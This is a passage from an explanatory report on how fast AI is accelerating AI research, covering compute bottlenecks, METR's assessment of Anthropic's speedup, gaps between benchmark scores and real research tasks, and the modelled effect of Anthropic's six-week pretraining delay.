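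In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as wages and chip prices changed. If companies switch readily to whichever has become cheaper, the two are good substitutes. The results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a company with ten times the compute and models ten times as large can run no more useful experiments than before.

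OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. This is some indirect evidence that agents replace people somewhat more easily than they replace compute, though the questions were hypothetical and the difference is small.

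One argument against a bottleneck is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Researchers short of chips may also look for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies found so many scale-dependent improvements because their budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, they might find more methods that work well in small training runs, as academic laboratories do. DeepSeek's response to the chip controls supports this.

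AI research may run short of good ideas before it runs short of chips. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on an attempt. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

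A company could settle much of the dispute by randomly giving some teams more compute and others more researchers, then comparing their results. This would be expensive, and no company has published such an experiment. If compute is a bottleneck, the research loop will need investment almost as much as the economic loop does.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside view of how AI contributes to AI research at a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records of test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its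 models.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR calls this judgement very uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed a good deal in late 2025.

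Employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal polls, those using the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

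Investment may explain more of the acceleration than METR guesses. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would help explain why the figure for all developers is lower.

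Faster progress also doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. A loop with a strength of 0.5 turns a 1 per cent outside improvement into a total improvement of 2 per cent. It can therefore double the rate of progress while staff and compute keep growing, but progress will slow when they stop growing. Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout METR's investigation.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Accepting the 80 per cent figure therefore largely means trusting METR. Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement that Chan and Huamani quote, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and that other developers could use them to go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,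 research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, although the company was about to sell shares and might seem to have had a reason to exaggerate its progress.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit Anthropic in the following 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes the findings to mean that fully automated AI research could be less than a year away if the trend continues. That goes well beyond METR's conclusion that there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration.

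### Tests compared with real research

The capability index uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, so its scores may overstate how much AI helps with ordinary research. Naam compared the task lengths predicted from such scores with records of work at two AI companies. AI agents reached an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The predicted lengths were 33 and 41 times as long.

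Some of the gap comes from how the tests measure time. METR bases its task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist who knows the code may finish the same task up to ten times as fast. Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes his own adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. But neither factor is large enough to explain the whole gap, which is more than thirtyfold.

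OpenAI's own figures look more impressive because they do not require 80 per cent success. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them.

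An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if a person can quickly spot the failures. But it can't replace that person, and in Cunningham and colleagues' model, the tasks that still need people can hold back the whole loop.

Judgement is one likely bottleneck. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

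Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is more likely to accelerate narrowly at first, with rapid gains in programming, mathematics and improving algorithms but slower gains in other work. The research loop could run on those skills alone. The economic loop would gain less, since customers also pay for work whose quality is hard to check.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by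 a median of two to three days.

A calculation with invented figures shows how starting a training run six weeks late can delay later models by only a few days. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year and the run would have taken 90 days. After six more weeks of research, training is 30 per cent more efficient, so the run takes only 69 days and the model arrives three weeks late. Suppose also that the dangerous capabilities will come from later models, and that this model would have made research on them 15 per cent faster. Going without it for three weeks sets that research back by just under three days.

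Other companies also kept training, so one of them might reach a dangerous capability first regardless of what Anthropic does. Anthropic had made a similar point in June, when it said that a halt by one company would change who leads but achieve nothing broader, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

The forecast comes from a model, and nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the delay. The effect would be larger if researchers learn things from a very large training run that they can't learn from small experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale-dependent improvements suggests. Research in the meantime could then recover less of the lost time.

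The delay is also a poor test of what investment contributes, because it changed when Anthropic would use its chips without requiring it to buy fewer. Anthropic could use the idle computing power for experiments or to serve customers. If it had also stopped its experiments, it would have lost close to the full six weeks.
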